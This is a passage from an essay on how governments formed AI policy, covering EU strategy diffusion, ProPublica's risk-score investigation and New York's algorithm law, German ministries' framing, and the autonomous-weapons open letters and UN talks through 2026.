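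The evidence from the European Union is better, because the request to write a strategy is on record. The Commission's December 2018 plan encouraged member states to produce one by mid-2019, setting out how much they would invest and how they would carry out the strategy. *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (af Malmborg and Trondal, 2023) used interviews and policy documents to study the Nordic countries, and found that the main elements of the EU's language about AI had entered national texts. How much each country adopted depended on the capacity of its own public bodies.

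After finishing his doctoral thesis, Frans af Malmborg said in the University of Agder's *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence* (2025) that the Nordic countries copied most of their AI policy from the EU. He found almost no disagreement in Swedish parliamentary debates from 2016 to 2022. A liberal might value AI for economic growth and an environmentalist for giving workers more free time, but both wanted more of it. He also thinks that industry largely shapes the EU's direction, and that EU policy rests on the idea that Europe must invest heavily to catch up with the United States and China. If he is right, the Nordic governments copied industry's views and the idea of a race along with the Commission's wording, and commentators' ideas could have spread the same way.

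Governments seem to have copied goals more faithfully than methods. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, identified 1,829 measures in the strategies of 22 countries and the EU, about 80 in each, and found considerable variation. Some governments relied on markets and industry self-regulation, while others combined public investment with binding rules. Governments also borrowed from countries that were not their neighbours. Singh, in *AI's shadow global governance*, finds regional clusters of strategies but also links between them, with Spain belonging to both a European and a Latin American group.

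Imitation explains the similarities among later national strategies much better than it explains the first ones. Canada had no national strategy to copy in 2017, when it gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a research organisation that had supported Hinton's work on neural networks since 2004. China had issued a three-year plan before the American reports appeared.

### Reporters, researchers and the New York law

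Concern about biased algorithms reached governments without celebrities promoting it. In 2014 Eric Holder, the US attorney general, warned that scores predicting whether a defendant would reoffend might be introducing bias into the courts. He called on the US Sentencing Commission to study them. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, later studied the scores itself and reported that the commission had not done so.

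For *Machine Bias* (May 2016), ProPublica reporters obtained the risk scores that the software had given to over 7,000 people after their arrests in a single Florida county, Broward, during 2013 and 2014. They then looked up which of these people faced new charges within two years. Only 20 per cent of the people the software had marked as likely to commit violent crimes went on to do so. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk score.

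Northpointe, which made the software, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right. Suppose the software assesses two groups of 100 people, and in each group 60 per cent of those it flags reoffend and 30 per cent of those it does not flag reoffend. If it flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, its warnings are equally reliable in both. But it has wrongly flagged 20 of the 55 people in the first group who do not reoffend, or 36 per cent, and only 8 of the 64 in the second, or about 13 per cent. Statisticians soon proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can be equally reliable for both and also make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both.

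By October 2016 the White House was discussing ProPublica's findings in its review of AI. In August 2017 James Vacca, a New York City council member from the Bronx, introduced a bill on the algorithms that city agencies used, according to Fordham IPLJ's *New York City's Push for Accountable Algorithms* (2018). In ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*, Vacca credits the investigation with inspiring him. Insiders rarely give such testimony of influence, but Vacca was speaking to the organisation he was praising.

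Vacca's first draft would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or police people. It would also have let members of the public submit their own data to see the results. Several members of the NYU Privacy Research Group testified in October 2017, according to the group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill*. InfoQ (2018) reports that technology companies objected that they might have to disclose proprietary information, while some policy experts feared security risks or people gaming the benefits system. The council dropped the source code requirement and in December voted unanimously for a task force instead.

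The law took effect the next month. New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* defines automated decision systems as computerised algorithms that make decisions or help make them, a definition broad enough to include some spreadsheets. The task force reported in November 2019 without having obtained a full list of the systems the city used. Mayor Bill de Blasio then created a post to oversee the city's algorithms.

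Journalists and researchers took the issue of bias from an investigation to a city law in nineteen months. They had less effect on national priorities, and the federal documents that Schiff studied seldom mentioned such scandals. The work of these journalists and researchers explains where much of the ethics framing came from, but not why governments put growth ahead of ethics.

### Ministries and their habits

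A government can decide which department should deal with AI even if it is unsure what AI is. Lemke and colleagues studied what German ministries said about AI in newspapers between November 2017 and November 2019. The health ministry connected AI only with health and the transport ministry only with transport, while the justice ministry mostly discussed civil rights. The labour and economics ministries, which helped lead work on the national strategy, linked AI to several fields. The research ministry was an exception and talked mostly about the economy.

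Political parties did much the same in parliament. The far-right AfD connected AI with crime, and the Left connected it with welfare and civil rights. The governing parties had left digital policy to individual ministries, although the Liberals and Greens wanted a separate digital ministry. The pattern may look stronger in the newspaper evidence than it was, because reporters are likely to ask a health minister about hospitals.

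The idea of AI as a contest between countries was also decades old. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) describes how Western politics in the 1950s and 1960s already framed AI as an advantage over rival powers. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and by the end of 1983 Britain had responded with the Alvey programme and the Pentagon with its Strategic Computing Initiative. Schmidt and Lee were therefore giving officials a familiar account of AI, with China as the rival instead of Japan.

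Galanos found that earlier funders of AI mostly wanted industrial or military results and cared little about artificial minds. Some of the British specialists he interviewed tailored their proposals to government funding priorities. When a ministry consults such specialists, their expert advice may repeat the ministry's own preferences.

Habit may also explain why governments that heard the same warnings responded differently. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) attributes differences among American, Chinese and European policy partly to much older ideas about what government should do with technology. Those ideas plausibly explain why the United States set up a commission on national security in 2018 while the European Union was drafting ethics guidelines.

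But habit cannot explain the timing, because the same ministries had much the same responsibilities in 2012, when they were doing very little about AI. Something must have convinced them later that the technology mattered, and the commentators remain a possible influence, along with AlphaGo, the companies and foreign governments.

### Autonomous weapons as a test

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Hawking and Musk publicly called for a specific remedy to these weapons, and diplomats recorded what governments agreed and when.

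Specialists and campaigners raised concerns about autonomous weapons before public figures outside the field did. The roboticist Noel Sharkey was warning about them in the British press in 2007. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012 and helped to launch the Stop Killer Robots campaign in April 2013. In November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to hold talks. They met in May 2014, the same month that Hawking and his co-authors published their article in *The Independent*, which mentioned that the UN and Human Rights Watch already favoured a treaty.

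The first open letter on autonomous weapons appeared on 28 July 2015, twenty months after governments had agreed to discuss them. The Future of Life Institute presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did Hassabis, Russell and eventually thousands of other AI and robotics researchers. The signatories argued that autonomous weapons would need no rare materials and would become cheap enough for terrorists and warlords to buy. They also compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

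The signatories wanted a ban on offensive weapons beyond "meaningful human control". Article 36, the organisation Richard Moyes later represented before the Commons committee, had introduced that phrase in 2013. Copied wording is good evidence of influence, but here the famous signatories had copied the specialists.

The second letter came out on 21 August 2017. Its 116 signatories were founders of robotics and AI companies, so Musk signed but Hawking did not. Governments had decided in December 2016 to move from informal talks to a formal group of experts. The group's first meeting was due to take place on the day the letter came out, but the UN had postponed it because some countries had not paid their dues. The founders welcomed the group and urged it to try harder, so they too were supporting a process that already existed.

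Newspapers around the world reported both letters, which gave the Geneva talks far more attention than such diplomacy usually gets. The researchers' signatures also strengthened the campaign's case, because a defence ministry could accuse Human Rights Watch of misunderstanding the technology but could not easily say this about the people who built it. By Stop Killer Robots' count, the number of governments supporting a ban rose from five in May 2014 to 19 in December 2016 and 26 in April 2018. Belgian scientists sent their government a similar letter in December 2017, and the country's parliament called for a ban the following July.

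The letters were probably only part of the reason for these new positions, because campaigners were lobbying diplomats throughout. Most of the new supporters also had no such weapons in development. China was an exception, but it wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, which it defined narrowly. Britain rejected a new prohibition in April 2015, before either letter, and still rejected one after both.

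On 21 November 2026 the parties to the convention agreed to start drafting rules. The decision followed 13 years of discussion, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covered these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Without the two letters,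 the talks would have begun on the same date and would very probably have met the same resistance.

### Amplification and access

Public figures often popularized specialists' ideas, as Hawking and Musk did with Bostrom's argument about superintelligence. Kissinger proposed a commission when Congress was already considering one. Officials who wanted more than a quotation usually consulted the specialists. If this explanation is right, governments would eventually have heard most of the same arguments from less famous people.

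Even if specialists' concerns would eventually have reached governments anyway, public figures may have affected when they did. Officials can attend to only a few subjects at a time, and the Future of Humanity Institute had existed for more than a decade when MPs questioned Cotton-Barratt in 2016. Obama remembered hearing the worry about superintelligent machines from Musk. If a philosopher's argument reaches a president because a billionaire can get a meeting, that meeting is one cause of what the president then does. Well-connected people also choose which specialists to repeat and how to simplify their arguments, as Musk did when he compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

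Access was most useful to people who also helped write the recommendations, as Schmidt did on the American commission and Floridi did in Brussels. Musk had no such role, and little seems to have followed from his conversation with Obama. Holder, who had more formal authority than any of them, asked for a study of risk scores but did not get one. Reporters who held no office did such a study themselves, and a White House report included their findings within five months.
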